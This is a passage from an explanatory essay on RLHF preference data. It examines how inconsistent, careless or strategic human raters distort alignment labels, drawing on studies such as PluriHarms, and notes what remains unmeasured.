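If raters were paid for matching each other, this rater would expect to earn more than twice as much by copying the majority as by answering honestly. Under the truth serum, the rater earns more by answering honestly, because B turned out to be more common than the panel predicted.

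The payment doesn't reward a long-standing minority of known size for speaking up. If everyone knows that 30% prefer B, the predicted and actual shares are equal, and both answers earn zero. The method also needs many raters on each question and an extra prediction from each of them, which would make ordinary comparisons slower and more expensive. Because the method affects only pay, a rater who cares enough about the system's behaviour can accept a lower payment and lie anyway.

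### Raters without a stable preference

All these incentives can affect a rater's answers only if the rater has a settled preference to report or conceal. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters often lack one on the contested questions that matter most in alignment. They studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two requests that differed only in wording, the ratings were more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of cases. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

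To identify inconsistent raters, the researchers sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, then divided this by how much random sets of that person's ratings varied. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings varied about as much within a theme as in a random set.

The more consistent half of raters judged requests to be 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half did. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent half changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. In an appendix that simulates panels of five, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half judged, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. If the dataset had about 150 requests, the 18.6% would match the two counts combined, and removing the less consistent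 raters alone would have changed about 11% of verdicts.

Either figure is large enough to matter, but neither proves that the remaining raters' verdicts were more genuine. A rater who considers some privacy requests harmless and others dangerous will give varied ratings within that theme and may look inconsistent. Less consistent raters were also more permissive, so removing them removes a point of view as well as noise. Demographic traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't predict from a rater's background who will be inconsistent.

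Raters also may not know what they chose. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports experiments in which annotators failed to notice when researchers swapped their stated preferences. People who don't notice such a swap are unlikely to be following a careful plan to steer the system, at least on that question. The paper also reports that reward models trained on unstable labels showed no visible change on standard tests.

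### Why noise, dissent and strategy look alike

Suppose three raters each match the panel's verdict on 70% of comparisons. The first honestly disagrees on the other 30%. The second clicks at random 60% of the time and otherwise agrees with the panel. The third agrees with the panel on every comparison but misreports on 30% of them to influence the system.

| Rater | Matches the panel | Gives the same answer when asked again |
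|---|---|---|
| Honest dissenter | 70% | 100% |
| Careless rater | 70% | 58% |
| Strategic rater | 70% | 100% |

Repeating questions exposes careless raters. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of 10,000 judgements at 50 cents each would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. But repetition can't distinguish raters who sincerely disagree with the majority from those who misreport strategically, because both answer consistently.

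Filtering for consistency can even favour exaggeration. An honest rater who mildly prefers A and picks it 73% of the time gives the same answer twice in about 61% of repeated comparisons. A rater who exaggerates the same preference by picking A 95% of the time repeats the answer in about 90%, and so looks more reliable.

Some methods treat disagreement itself as a sign of unreliability. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every comparison has one hidden true preference. Its method estimates that preference from all the answers and scores each rater by how often they match it, so a rater who steadily disagrees with the panel gets a low reliability score. Comparisons that divide the panel also count for less in training, with a weight of 0.5 for an even split and up to 1 for a unanimous answer.

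Cai and Li's filter for ordinary users has a similar weakness. Each user compares answers from a stronger and a weaker model. If attentive users prefer the stronger model 70% of the time, the filter treats someone who picks it only 50% of the time as clicking at random, though that person may like the weaker model's shorter or blunter answers. Cai and Li suggest grouping users when their questions differ, which could help if the groups also reflect differences in taste. A strategic user can pass the filter by choosing the better answer on ordinary questions and lying only on a few others.

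Noise may also follow a pattern. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers how working conditions could systematically shift one person's labels. If fatigue shifts several raters' labels in the same direction, those raters could look like a group with a shared view.

### What nobody has measured

To tell strategic answers from sincere dissent, researchers need to see the same people answer under different rules. Apparently no one has published an experiment in which researchers tell people hired to rate AI outputs that a rule protects minorities and then check whether their answers change. Laboratory tests of rules that average people's answers or take the median show that people exaggerate when the rule rewards it, but the experimenters assigned participants their preferences and paid them according to the outcome.

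The closest evidence shows that what raters are told about a system can affect their answers. In an experiment described in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), participants watched videos that made a self-driving car seem either safe or unsafe, then compared 15 pairs of driving clips. The videos changed participants' preferences by changing their beliefs about what the car could do, but the participants had nothing to gain by lying.

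A direct test would randomly assign raters to be told nothing about how their ratings are combined, that the developer takes a plain average, or that the worst-off group gets extra weight. It would also need to measure true preferences, for example by recording which system each rater later chooses for their own use. If raters told about the extra weight rated compromises lower than the others did but still chose systems that compromise, this would be good evidence that they had understated their satisfaction. Researchers also don't know how often hired AI raters lie about which group they belong to, or how many dissenters copy the majority to pass checks.

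### How much strategic raters matter

Strategic misreporting is probably a minor worry with today's hired raters. They know little about the aggregation rule, gain nothing from the system's behaviour beyond what any user gains, and usually have little influence on the result. Unstable preferences, careless answers and pressure to conform can distort ratings without any such knowledge or motive, and there is direct evidence for the first two. Replacing an average with a strategyproof rule would not fix any of these problems.

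That case weakens when developers invite the public to help decide how AI systems should behave. People who volunteer are more likely to care about the result, and a developer who wants the process to be legitimate has to explain how it works, which gives participants the knowledge that hired raters lack. Organisations can also tell supporters how to answer, as the Telegram channel did with Community Notes. A rule that gives a small group extra weight makes each recruit more valuable. An and Du list pluralistic aggregation and resistance to strategic manipulation among the field's open problems.

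Some kinds of misreport will become common faster than others. People already falsely claim to belong to a group wherever membership brings money, and exaggeration takes little knowledge. Lies that depend on knowing other people's ballots will probably stay rare unless someone organises them.
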